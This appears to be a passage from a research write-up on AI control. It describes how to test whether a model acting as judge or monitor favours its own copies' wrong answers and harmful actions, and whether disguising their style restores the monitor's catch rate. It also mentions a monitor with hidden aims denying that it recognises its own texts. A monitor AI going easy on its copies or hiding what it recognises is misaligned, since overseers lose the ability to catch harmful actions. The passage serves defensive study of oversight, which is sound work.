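To test recognition, the developer should show the judge the same texts before and after rewriting, both singly and in pairs. The texts should come from the judge's own model, related models and other laboratories' models. Results for single texts should be reported as d-prime or a ranking by confidence, so that a judge that has only become more reluctant to claim texts as its own doesn't appear to have lost the ability to recognise them. The developer should also train a classifier to identify which model wrote the rewritten texts, since a later model may learn to use whatever evidence remains. A monitor with hidden aims might deny recognising anything, which is one reason to run other kinds of test as well.

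The test of verdicts needs questions with known answers that the judge got wrong. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one, and then another model's wrong answer with the same right one. Ideally both wrong answers reach the same conclusion, so that belief affects them equally. The developer rewrites all the answers in the same way and calculates

$$D = (V_{\text{own}} - V'_{\text{own}}) - (V_{\text{other}} - V'_{\text{other}})$$

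Here $V$ is the share of votes for the wrong answer before rewriting and $V'$ is the share afterwards. If votes for the judge's own wrong answers fall from 60% to 50%, and votes for the other model's fall from 50% to 46%, $D$ is 6 points. The other 4 points of the 10-point fall would have occurred whoever had written the answer. The judge still favours its own wrong answers by 4 points, compared with 10 before. The developer should repeat the test with questions the judge got right, to check that the disguise doesn't also reduce its votes for correct answers.

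For a monitor, the last test matters most. The developer collects harmful actions with known faults, some by copies of the monitor and some by unrelated authors, and mixes them with harmless ones. The monitor scores the original and rewritten versions of each action. Rewriting might raise or lower all the scores, so the developer should set a separate alarm threshold for each version, so that the same share of harmless actions triggers an alarm in both. Any fall in the catch rate for unrelated authors' harmful actions estimates how much evidence the rewriting destroys. The change in the catch rate for the copies' harmful actions includes both this loss and any benefit from the disguise, so the developer should use that change to decide whether to disguise the style.

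The number of harmful actions needed to detect the disguise's benefit depends on how lenient the monitor is. If the disguise raises the catch rate from 61.5% to 73.5%, as in the earlier example with a 30-point drop, about 240 harmful actions in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If recognition lowers the catch rate by only 2 points, the disguise raises it from 88.1% to 88.9%, and the developer needs about 25,000 actions in each condition. Scoring the same actions in both conditions reduces these numbers, but a benefit that small would still be hard to confirm, and a careless paraphrase could easily cancel it.
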